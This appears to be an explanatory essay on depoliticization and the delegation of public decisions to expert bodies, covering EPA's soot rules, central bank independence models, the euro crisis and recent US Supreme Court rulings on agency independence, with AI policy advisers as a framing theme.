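# AI advice and the depoliticization of contested public decisions

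## What does it mean to depoliticize a public decision?

Depoliticization means moving a decision, or the way people describe it, out of open political dispute, although somebody is still making a political choice. Governments have long done this by handing contested matters to central banks, regulators and other expert bodies, many of which later faced a political backlash. Political scientists have studied the practice closely since about 2001. It matters again now because officials ask AI systems for analysis and recommendations on public policy. Some observers fear that such advice will make political choices look technical, while others think it could reveal hidden choices. Both sides argue mostly in terms that political scientists developed before these AI systems existed.

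### Value choices and technical questions

In February 2024, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limit on the annual average level of fine particles, often called soot, in outdoor air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA estimated in its *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and cost $590 million that year.

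How many deaths a limit prevents is a technical question, meaning one that expertise, calculation or fact-finding can answer. The answer may be uncertain. EPA estimated the yearly benefits at $22 billion to $46 billion because it used two epidemiological studies with different results. But better data would narrow that range, and people with opposed politics could accept the same estimate.

How much a society should spend to prevent one death is a value choice. It depends on what people think matters and for whom, and evidence alone cannot settle it. EPA's figures imply a cost of about $131,000 per death avoided, using the highest estimate of deaths avoided. One person may find that cheap and another may object that the wrong people are paying, and neither has miscalculated. Philosophers dispute how sharply facts can be separated from values, but the two questions about soot clearly call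 for different kinds of answer.

Economists do have a method that seems to answer the spending question with data. They estimate the "value of a statistical life", which EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Analysts update it to the year of their study and apply it regardless of the age or income of the people at risk.

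EPA's value of a statistical life rests on real evidence about what people pay for safety. Using it to judge a policy also requires judgments that this evidence does not settle. One must decide that willingness to pay is the right measure of a life-saving rule, that one figure should serve for rich and poor alike, and that the total matters more than who gains and who loses. EPA concedes that a cost-benefit test ignores how benefits and costs fall on different people. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) also called the data behind its figure dated and warned that they may reflect obsolete preferences about risk and income. In *As the VSL Turns*, the law professor Douglas Kysar (2011) argued that technical jargon was obscuring moral decisions. EPA's figure at the time was $7.9 million, derived from studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

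Dropping the dollar figure does not remove the value choice either. Harvard Law School's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that on January 12, 2026, EPA released an analysis that stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone. WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) notes that the accompanying rule weakened pollution limits on power plant turbines. The agency gave a technical reason. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes the rule as saying that the old figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios that declining to monetize a health effect is different from declining to consider it. That is true, and doubts about precision are legitimate. But a regulator who reports costs in dollars and deaths without a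 dollar value has also made a judgment about how much weight readers will give the deaths, and the word "precision" does not make that judgment apparent. This is technical framing, which means presenting a question as one that expertise can answer when part of it is a value choice.

### How governments depoliticize

Peter Burnham, a British political economist, gave the concept much of its present form in a 2001 article on Tony Blair's Labour government. He argued that earlier British governments had intervened directly in the economy, through limits on pay rises, public ownership and central planning, and voters knew whom to blame for the results. Later governments tied themselves to rules and sought the confidence of financial markets, which allowed ministers to shed responsibility for unpopular outcomes such as lower pay settlements. Burnham did not think that ministers had given up power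 by doing this. Burnham (2015) later wrote in *Depoliticisation* that state managers place the contested character of governing "at one remove" and may, paradoxically, increase their political control.

In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) sorted the tactics politicians use to depoliticize decisions into three kinds: handing a decision to another body, binding it by a rule, and persuading people that there is no choice to make.

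When politicians delegate a decision, they set the broad aims and leave particular cases to appointed officials. Central banks are the best-known example. Another is Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which judged whether the National Health Service should pay for a given drug. Its appraisal of the breast cancer drug Herceptin became a public controversy in 2005 and 2006, but formal procedure and a habit of deferring to scientific expertise largely shielded the institute from the pressure. Yet deciding which patients to treat on a limited budget is clearly a choice about values.

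A rule works differently, because it settles many decisions in advance. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which required the government to keep the pound within a set band against other European currencies. If that meant high interest rates, ministers could point to the band as the reason. The political choices were to join and to stay in as unemployment rose. Currency traders forced the pound out in September 1992, and the government immediately had to decide again what interest rates should be used for.

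A government can depoliticize a decision through persuasion, without passing a law or creating an institution. Blair's ministers described the global movement of capital as a fixed condition to which any sensible government had to adapt, which made their break with older Labour policies look necessary. Flinders and Buller call this preference-shaping. Of the tactics they identify, it is the hardest to document, because opponents have nothing to repeal and researchers must show that people came to see fewer options than they actually had.

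Real cases combine these tactics. EPA set the soot limit under a rule from Congress, which barred it from considering cost at that stage and allowed cost to count only when states carry out the limit. The agency also had to choose a level "requisite to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety". That phrase sounds scientific, but deciding how wide a margin is adequate is a value choice. The decision had little insulation from politicians, because the president can dismiss EPA's head. An independent agency, by contrast, is a public body with a legal mandate whose leaders elected politicians cannot freely direct or dismiss.

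### Beyond the government

Politicians carry out all the tactics in Flinders and Buller's scheme. Flinders and Matt Wood argued in 2014 that this left out the media, interest groups and ordinary people. Wood (2014), in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, sets out their alternative, which builds on the political scientist Colin Hay's picture of issues moving between spheres. Governmental depoliticization is the familiar kind, in which ministers pass decisions to technocrats or arm's-length bodies. Societal depoliticization happens when journalists, campaigners and politicians stop discussing a matter, so that it becomes a private concern rather than a public one. Discursive depoliticization goes further, and people speak of the matter as fate. Climate change is depoliticized in this sense if nobody suggests that humans can do anything about it, even if the country argues loudly about it. So is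 immigration when every speaker in a heated debate proposes only to restrict it, and austerity when people routinely describe it as the natural course for a government.

These forms can occur separately. Wood's examples are fertility treatment and prostitution, which governments may manage at arm's length while the public argues about them intensely.

Burnham's *Depoliticisation* (2014) objects that expansive uses of the term lose precision and end in the claim that "depoliticisation is everywhere", and would keep it for what state managers do in a crisis. The objection is fair for societal depoliticization in particular, since public attention drifts away from most subjects for innocent reasons. But Burnham's limit seems too narrow, because it would exclude an official's memo, or a software system's summary of options, that describes a value choice as a calculation. A usable middle position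 requires that a value choice is still being made and that some identifiable act or way of speaking has taken it out of open dispute. Wamsley's *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (2024) observes that researchers have in any case carried the concept well beyond economic policy, where it began. Recent work deals with the populist backlash against rule by experts.

### The choice moves and can come back

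None of these tactics removes the political choice, because somebody picked the band for the pound and somebody at EPA picked 9 micrograms. The choice can therefore return to open dispute, which is called repoliticization. Fawcett and Marsh's *Depoliticisation, Governance and Political Participation* (2014) argues that depoliticization and repoliticization happen at the same time, and the soot limit supports this. EPA kept the limit at 12 micrograms in 2020. By 2024 the science had advanced and the presidency had changed hands, and a review ordered by President Biden led to the cut to 9. Under President Trump the agency asked a court to strike down its own rule, arguing in part that it had been unreasonable to ignore the costs to business. Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*, reported that the judges unanimously refused on June 26. Two months later business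 groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

A depoliticized decision is not necessarily a bad one. Flinders and Buller found that ministers, think tanks, the World Bank and the United Nations all recommended depoliticization. The World Bank and the United Nations recommended it to developing countries as a way to strengthen the state and gain credibility with markets. Defenders argue that some decisions are better made by people who are not thinking about the next election. Critics object to this distance from voters, and a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post links it to an increasingly opaque British government and to citizens' loss of faith in politics. Critics' larger worry is technocracy, meaning rule by people or systems that claim authority through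 expertise rather than election.

### Legitimacy

Whether it is acceptable to depoliticize a decision is a question about legitimacy, the right to exercise public power. In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2007) argues that legitimacy matters because every government sometimes needs people to comply with decisions that go against their wishes or interests. If people believe they ought to comply, the government can rule without constant surveillance and punishment. Scharpf therefore separates the normative question of which arguments actually create a duty to obey from the empirical question of whether people believe they have such a duty and act on that belief.

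Perceived legitimacy concerns only the empirical question of whether people accept a power as rightful. It can rise and fall while the institution stays the same. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union dropped from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012. Trust surveys measure even perception only roughly, because what people say is only loosely connected to what they do, and some obey out of fear. A survey showing that citizens trust an expert body or an AI system does not show whether they should.

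Scharpf also distinguished two sources of legitimacy, using Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Input legitimacy is government "by the people", in which citizens take part and those who govern respond to them. Output legitimacy is government "for the people", in which policies work and serve citizens' interests. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of European politics, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the governing process between input and output. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, presents it as governing with the people.

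For the soot limit, input legitimacy came from the Congress that passed the Clean Air Act and from the election of a president who wanted the limit reviewed. The limit would gain output legitimacy by preventing deaths, if the projections hold. Throughput legitimacy came from the scientific review, the nearly 700,000 public comments EPA received, and the courts. The courts also provide contestability, meaning that people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered.

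Many scholars assume that good results can make up for weak citizen participation, and vice versa. Independent agencies rely heavily on this trade-off. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge procedure by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They hold that even excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or for citizens having no say, but that bad procedure can cast doubt on results and participation alike. So even if an adviser explained its reasoning perfectly, the question of who had authorized the choice would remain open.

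### Advice and decision

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and answer questions usefully. Current models can also search documents, run calculations and carry out long analyses. An AI adviser is an AI system, now often a language model, that gives officials analysis, options or recommendations while a human formally decides.

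The word "formally" matters, and the soot case shows a real gap between advice and decision. Members of EPA's committee of outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, agreed that the annual limit should change, and a majority recommended a level between 8 and 10 micrograms. EPA chose 9. A majority also wanted to cut the separate daily limit from 35 micrograms to between 25 and 30, while a minority would have left it unchanged. EPA kept it at 35. The agency then had to defend its rule in public.

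Delegating a decision means giving a body or system the power to make it, or so much influence that its advice settles it in practice. An official who signs whatever an adviser recommends has delegated the decision. What she asks the adviser also affects how much she delegates. If she asks how many deaths limits of 8, 9 and 10 micrograms would each prevent, she has asked a technical question and kept the value choice for herself. But if she asks what the limit should be, any definite answer includes a judgment about how much protection is enough, even if that judgment is unstated.

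## Why do elected governments hand decisions to independent experts?

A legislature that sets up an independent agency gives away power on purpose, whereas a busy official may start following an adviser without deciding to. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe how, over half a century, Western European governments gave unelected bodies power over utilities, telecommunications, antitrust, the media, and some health and welfare benefits.

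Politicians have three main reasons to delegate. They may want to make a promise people will believe, use knowledge they lack, or let somebody else take the blame. Voters may also want credible promises and expert decisions, but shifting blame mainly serves the politician.

### Keeping a promise

Economists developed the argument about promises to explain inflation. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because firms and workers set wages with expected prices in mind. Once wages are set, though, unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and firms hire more. The government then has a reason to break its promise of low inflation, and people who foresee this will not believe it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in 1977, and *A Positive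 Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) used it to explain why inflation stays too high.

A short model shows how this works. Suppose the government wants to minimize this loss:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Here π is inflation and y is output, measured as a percentage above or below the level that markets reach by themselves. The government would like output to be k. The number λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to missing its output goal, compared with missing zero inflation. Output depends on surprise:

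y = b(π − πᵉ)

The inflation people expected is πᵉ, and b measures how strongly output responds when actual inflation differs from it.

The government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it takes πᵉ as fixed. It substitutes the second equation into the first and sets the derivative with respect to π to zero:

π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

People understand the government's position and predict its choice correctly, so πᵉ = π. The equation then gives π = λbk and y = 0, which means the government gets inflation and no extra output.

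Let λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, so the government wants output to be 4 percent higher. Inflation is then 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 percent, output does not change, and the loss is 6. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, output would be the same and the loss would be 4. But if people believed the promise, the government could break it by creating inflation of 1.33 percent, which would raise output by 1.33 percent and cut the loss to about 2.67.

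A government might keep its promise because breaking it would damage its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, assume that people punish a broken promise by expecting high inflation in the next period. A patient government then keeps inflation lower than in the basic model, though usually still above the ideal. An impatient one does little better than a government with no reputation to lose. Alesina and Stella (2010) point out in *The Politics of Monetary Policy* that elections may make governments impatient.

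Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed delegation as a remedy, showing that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 percent. Measured with the society's own λ of 0.5, the loss drops from 6 to 4.08, almost as low as under a perfect promise.

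Rogoff's banker does less than the government would to protect output from unexpected shocks. Suppose a shock would otherwise cut output by 3 percent after people have formed their expectations. A government with a λ of 0.5 would let inflation rise by one point, and output would fall by 2 percent. The banker would let inflation rise by only 0.27 points, and output would fall by 2.73 percent. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

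The banker needs independence because of the same shock. In a bad year the government would like to dismiss the banker, and people who expect this will not believe that inflation will stay low. Alesina and Stella describe a refinement by the economist Susanne Lohmann, who argued in 1992 that dismissal should be difficult but possible. The bank then follows its own preferences in ordinary times and gives way to the government in a severe crisis. They add that it is hard to decide what counts as a crisis.

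### Whose goal is it?

Barro and Gordon assume that everyone puts the same relative weight, λ, on inflation and unemployment. Setting λ is a value choice, and a worker with an insecure job and a retiree on a fixed pension could choose different weights without either being wrong. Evidence on the harm from inflation might narrow their disagreement, but Barro and Gordon conceded that economists had no convincing account of why inflation is very harmful.

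Without shocks in the model, this disagreement does no harm. Output is zero whoever is in charge, so the worker and the retiree both gain from lower inflation. Their interests conflict when a shock arrives, because the banker's λ then determines how much output the country gives up to keep prices stable.

It is less clear whether k is a preference. Alesina and Stella say it is not really one. It stands for the output an economy would produce without distortions such as taxes or union wages above the market level, which economists can try to estimate. But taxes and benefits affect the size of k, as Barro and Gordon note, and governments set both through politics. Calling unemployment benefits a distortion also means judging them against an economy without them, which someone who values job security might refuse to do. So k mixes an estimate with value choices.

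Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) question whether a strict central bank leaves average unemployment unchanged. In their model, such a bank changes which politicians win elections, which makes unemployment higher but less volatile. They also find that incumbents in developed countries are more likely to win re-election when the central bank has a single inflation mandate. That finding fits their model but is not direct evidence about unemployment. If they are right, choosing a strict central banker leaves some people worse off even in calm years.

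One compromise is for politicians to set the goal and the central bank to decide how to pursue it. In Britain, the government chooses the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. This leaves one important value choice to people whom voters can remove. Alesina and Stella object that if politicians can change the target at will, nobody will believe their promise to keep inflation low. The objection has force, although a public change of target is easier to notice than a policy that quietly lets inflation rise. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, includes a settled public goal among his conditions for delegating power.

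### The evidence on central banks

Researchers test the theory by scoring how independent each central bank is. Early scores were based on statutes that determine who appoints the bank's leaders and for how long, whether the government can overturn its decisions, whether it has a clear objective, and whether it controls its own finances. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers used such scores in a 1993 study of industrial countries. They confirmed that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and found no effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This matches the basic model, in which lower inflation does not reduce output.

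Alesina and Stella's survey describes the studies that followed, many of which weakened the result:

- **Other causes.** Campillo and Miron found in 1997 that openness to trade, political stability and tax considerations explained inflation much better than central bank independence did. Brumm replied in 2000 that they had ignored errors in measuring independence, and he again found a strong link.
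- **Law and practice.** Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared statutes with practice, including how often governments replaced central bank governors. For 1960 to 1980 they found that independence went with stable prices in industrial countries but not in developing ones.
- **Period.** Crowe and Meade applied the old legal measures to 2000–2004 and found no meaningful relationship. By then most countries had low inflation, and average independence had roughly doubled since the 1980s, to above 0.6 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.
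- **Choice of measure.** Klomp and de Haan pooled the published studies in 2008 and found that the result for rich countries depended on the measure of independence and the years covered.

Even a solid correlation between central bank independence and low inflation would not show that independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence lowers inflation only where society already agrees on lowering it, or where groups that want low inflation are dominant. Such countries would choose independent central banks and have low inflation for the same reason. Statistical attempts to separate cause from effect have given conflicting answers.

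Alesina and Stella accept much of Posen's point but would still advise a new country to make its central bank independent. They think independence can help where people want lower inflation but not strongly enough to get it. Their reading is fair, though Alesina was defending a literature he had helped to start. The evidence suggests that independence can help a country reach a goal many people already share. There is much weaker evidence that experts can create that agreement, and no statistical result can settle how much unemployment a country should accept in a bad year.

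### Using expertise

The case for expertise seems simpler, since ministers cannot know which drugs are safe or how banks fail. Leruth and Tortola (2025), in *The politics of expertise in the covid-19 pandemic*, start from the political theorist Giovanni Sartori's principle that experts should define the means of policy and politicians the ends. They explain that this line blurs when politicians set a vague goal, because the people who carry it out also help to define it, and outsiders find this hard to notice. The soot limit's "adequate margin of safety", discussed earlier, is an example of such a goal.

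Governments' need for knowledge explains why they hire experts but not why they make them independent, because ministers could get advice and still make the decisions themselves. Economists have offered two explanations for independence, both based on incentives.

The first reason is to avoid pandering. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* models an official who knows which of two actions is better for the public. Voters have only a hunch, which is right more often than not. Some officials share the public's interests and others do not, and voters cannot tell them apart. If an elected official cares enough about staying in office, she takes the popular action even when she knows it is the worse one.

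Suppose voters' hunches are right 60 percent of the time and 70 percent of officials share the public's interests. Over two decisions, one before an election and one after, voters deciding for themselves would get 1.2 right on average. An official whom nobody can remove would get 1.4 right. An elected official would get 1.3 right, because she copies the voters before the election and follows her own preference after it. If voters' hunches were right 80 percent of the time, they would do best to decide for themselves.

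Elections work much better when voters soon learn whether a decision was good, because officials then gain by choosing well. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials suit technical decisions, where voters know little, information is hard to get and results are slow to appear. They would leave the most important decisions to elected politicians or voters, and give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones. They also favor unelected officials where a majority is likely to do serious harm to a minority, as with constitutional courts. Their argument about technical decisions assumes that one action is better for the public as a whole.

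The second explanation concerns effort. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini assume that top officials want to appear as able as possible, to win a future job or a good reputation, while politicians need only enough support to win. If a task is so hard that people differ widely in their ability to do it, good results are a strong sign of talent, so officials work harder. Politicians work less, because more of the result depends on talent, which effort cannot change. The explanation fits the delegation of monetary policy, public debt management and utility regulation, but it fits foreign policy badly, because that is also difficult and politicians keep it for themselves.

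In a sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) add conditions that bear directly on value choices. They prefer politicians when society's wishes are uncertain, when flexibility is valuable, or when compensating the losers is important. They prefer officials when politicians would think too short-term or when vested interests have a lot at stake.

### Efficiency and redistribution

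Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who studied European regulators, argued that governments may delegate policies that aim at efficiency, meaning policies that could leave everybody better off, such as making sellers disclose the risks of a financial product. Policies that take from some people to give to others need the consent of a majority, so he thought elected politicians should decide them. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argued that the remedy for doubts about the legitimacy of regulators in charge of efficiency policies was stronger accountability, not less independence.

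Alesina and Tabellini take a different view of redistribution. In their model, a policy produces a sum of money for three voters. A politician needs only two votes, so he splits the money equally between two voters and gives the third nothing. He can then produce a smaller sum and still win. An unelected official is judged on the total, and voters who do not yet know which of the three they will be prefer him, provided he follows an instruction to divide the money equally. Evidence from India gives this some support. Its Finance Commission, an independent body, shares revenue among the states by set criteria, and a 2005 study by Stuti Khemani found its transfers fairer by those criteria than the transfers made by a commission of politicians.

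The proviso about instructions matters most. Equal shares are an obvious rule for three identical voters, but real disputes over taxes or benefits are largely about what a fair rule would be. Majone's line keeps officials from settling that question, so it seems the safer guide.

But it is hard to apply. The soot limit corrects a market failure, because polluters do not pay for the illness they cause, yet it also helps people who live near power plants at the expense of the plants' owners and customers. Monetary policy redistributes too. Alesina and Stella acknowledge this and say that its effects on different groups are less clear and direct than those of a tax, which they give as one reason politicians are willing to delegate it. If so, politicians find a task easy to hand over when its losers are hard to see.

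### Someone to blame

Politicians decide what to delegate, and they need not use any of these tests. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, modeled politicians who care only about re-election and the rewards of office. Voters in the model know who handles each task, so they judge a politician only on the tasks he has kept. He keeps control of redistribution, which wins votes, and of policies that attract campaign contributions. He hands over areas where much can go wrong. This division of tasks generally differs from the one that would serve society best.

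Central banks give politicians someone to blame for a weak economy. Alesina and Stella recall that European politicians in the early 2000s often blamed slow growth on the European Central Bank's interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, the political scientist Sarah Binder says the US Congress also needs someone to blame when the economy goes badly, and that it can rewrite the law governing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress can thus avoid responsibility while keeping its power, much as Burnham described British ministers doing. Researchers have since run experiments on whether officials who follow an algorithm's advice also escape blame.

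Independent bodies can shift blame too. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, and inflation peaked at over 13 percent in 1980, according to PBS's *Paul Volcker's legacy helped shape an independent Federal Reserve*. In October 1979 the Fed stopped steering short-term interest rates closely and announced that it would control money supply growth instead. Interest rates climbed to nearly 20 percent, and the economy fell into what was then its deepest recession since the 1930s.

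The sociologist Greta Krippner examined this episode in *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011), using records of Fed meetings. Fed officials knew that voters and Congress would resent very high interest rates. She argues that announcing a target for the money supply let them describe the rates as set by the market rather than by the Fed. Financial deregulation gave officials more reason to do this. Legal ceilings on the interest that banks paid depositors had once cut off lending before rates rose very far. As these ceilings were removed, rates had to rise much further to slow the economy.

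Krippner's account can hold even if the Fed also had a technical reason for the money target, since small changes in interest rates had failed to stop inflation during the 1970s. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* also draws on minutes and transcripts but stresses a change outside the Fed. It argues that political constraints eased after 1979, so the Fed could knowingly risk a recession. The two accounts are compatible, because officials with more room to act could still want protection from the anger that followed. Until the Fed dropped the procedure in 1982, after inflation had fallen, Congress could blame the Fed for high interest rates and the Fed could attribute them to the market.

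## Why did independent expert bodies meet a backlash?

The Federal Reserve kept its independence despite anger over Volcker's interest rates, but later experts fared worse. In the euro crisis, which began in 2010, voters in Greece and Italy deserted parties that had accepted experts' terms. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court weakened federal agencies by ending a form of judicial deference to them. In 2026 it gave the president the power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent.

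### The lenders and Greece

In late 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and investors soon demanded interest rates it could not afford. In May 2010 the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Greece €110 billion in installments. Officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF, whom Greeks called the troika, visited Athens to check that the government was meeting the lenders' conditions, which included cuts to public pay and pensions, higher taxes and changes to labor law.

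Economists could estimate how far output would fall if Greece cut its spending, but deciding who should bear the losses was a value choice. The lenders could have made banks and other holders of Greek debt accept less than they were owed, but they did not do so until 2012, when many of those investors had already sold their holdings or been repaid. IMF rules allowed a loan as large as Greece's only if the borrower's debt was very likely to be sustainable. The IMF's staff could not conclude that it was, so the IMF added an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. Protecting the rest of Europe may have been a good reason for the exception. But the IMF had made a choice between Greek pensioners and foreign creditors by amending a rule on debt sustainability, and few voters would have recognized the amendment as that kind of choice.

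Greek voters had little chance to change the loan terms. On October 31, 2011, Prime Minister George Papandreou announced a referendum on a new loan package. The leaders of Germany and France replied that the real question would be whether Greece stayed in the euro, and Papandreou dropped the plan within days. Lucas Papademos, an economist and former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him. Before approving the second loan in early 2012, eurozone finance ministers wanted written assurance from Greek party leaders that they would carry out the program after the next election.

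In that election, in May 2012, the two parties that had taken turns governing Greece since the 1970s together won 32 percent of the vote, down from 77 percent in 2009. The left-wing Syriza came second, and the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn entered parliament. By July 2015 Syriza led the government, and 61 percent of voters rejected the lenders' latest terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted a new program that was at least as strict.

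### Italy's government of experts

Italy had no lending program, so the pressure came in a private letter. On August 5, 2011, ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet and his incoming successor, Mario Draghi, wrote to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi asking for changes to pensions, wage bargaining, dismissal rules and the running of local public services. They suggested passing some of these by decree. Within days the ECB began buying Italian government bonds, which lowered Italy's borrowing costs. An Italian newspaper published the letter in September.

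Leruth and Tortola suggest the ECB as an example of experts with a narrow mandate (stable prices) and wide freedom in how to fulfill it. The rules for dismissing Italian workers are well outside that mandate. The ECB's defenders could argue that it would have been reckless to buy the bonds of a government that would not repair its finances. That would justify asking for a smaller deficit, but it is a weaker reason for specifying how Italy should achieve one. The letter came close to technocracy, in which experts choose the ends of policy as well as the means.

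Berlusconi lost his majority in November 2011 and resigned. Italy's president asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, to form a government, and Monti chose ministers from outside the political parties. The lower house approved his government by 556 votes to 61. Italy was therefore still a democracy, and Monti could govern only while the parties voted for his laws. The arrangement suited the parties, which helped to raise the retirement age and bring back a tax on family homes while Monti took most of the blame.

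In the February 2013 election, Monti's centrist alliance won less than 11 percent of the vote. The Five Star Movement, a new party that campaigned against the entire political class, won more than 25 percent. Many Italians had welcomed Monti when he took office, so a dislike of experts cannot fully explain why they later rejected him.

### The American agencies

In the United States, the attack on expert bodies took place largely in the courts. From 1984, under the *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, partly because agencies know more than judges about subjects such as air pollution. Caputo (2026) recalls in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the deliberations over *Chevron* that when he got confused, he went with the agency. The Court also justified *Chevron* on democratic grounds, because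 agencies answer to an elected president and judges do not.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The justices held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. Courts still defer to agencies on questions of fact, and Congress can still give agencies discretion within constitutional limits.

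Applying the unclear words in a law, such as "unfair" or "reasonable", often requires a value choice. The *Loper Bright* ruling gave federal judges more say over what those words permit. It therefore moved some choices from expert agencies to judges, who serve for life and whom voters cannot remove. Supporters reply that Congress can always write a clearer law. That is true in principle, but Congress often leaves a word vague because its members cannot agree on anything more precise.

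The second ruling concerned who controls the officials themselves. Five commissioners run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Congress gave them seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

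On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, brings lawsuits and enforces some 80 laws, and that the Constitution gives that power to the president. He wrote that people unhappy with how officials use it should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also doubted that independence had ever kept politics out, arguing that protecting officials from the president does not lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" because it often makes them more obedient to Congress.

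Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which welcomed the ruling, quotes him as calling the idea of neutral technical experts at the FTC a bit "quaint". Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, arguing that independence had been central to Congress's plans for these agencies and that the public and regulated firms had relied on it.

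The ruling directly covers only the FTC's commissioners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. Roberts left room for Congress to create independent bodies that help with its own work and use no executive power. He referred to earlier cases that treated investigating and informing as such help. An agency that only advises Congress might therefore keep its independence even if regulatory agencies lose theirs.

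### Why the Federal Reserve was different

In *Slaughter*, Roberts left open whether the president could also dismiss the governors of the Federal Reserve. He described the Fed as a possible exception, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the early republic without full presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part.

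The Court addressed the Fed's case in a second decision the same day. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. Trump had also complained that the Fed was not cutting interest rates quickly enough, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court, for now, blocks Trump from firing Fed board member*.

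In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. It ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. Roberts, again writing for the majority, also held that her protection from dismissal is constitutional, because monetary policy "should not be subject to political interference". The government had argued that only the president could judge whether he had good cause. Roberts rejected this by citing *Loper Bright*, the decision that had ended courts' deference to agencies, and so used it to help protect an agency from the president.

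The reasoning in the two cases is hard to reconcile. If voters must be able to trace the use of power to someone they can remove, that matters at least as much for interest rates as for misleading advertisements. Roberts relied mainly on history to explain the difference, but a Just Security essay argues that the history is faulty and that the exception fails on its own terms. A better defense might be the economists' argument about promises, which applies strongly to inflation but only weakly to consumer protection.

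The exception also has uncertain limits. The Fed regulates banks as well as setting interest rates, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that justices on both sides asked how much executive power it may use while its governors are protected. Cook's position is also unsettled. In November 2026, she and the Justice Department asked the judge to pause her lawsuit while a White House "committee of inquiry" considered the allegations, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). The administration set a hearing for December 14. Her lawyer said she would not attend under the terms offered, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

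### What drove the backlash?

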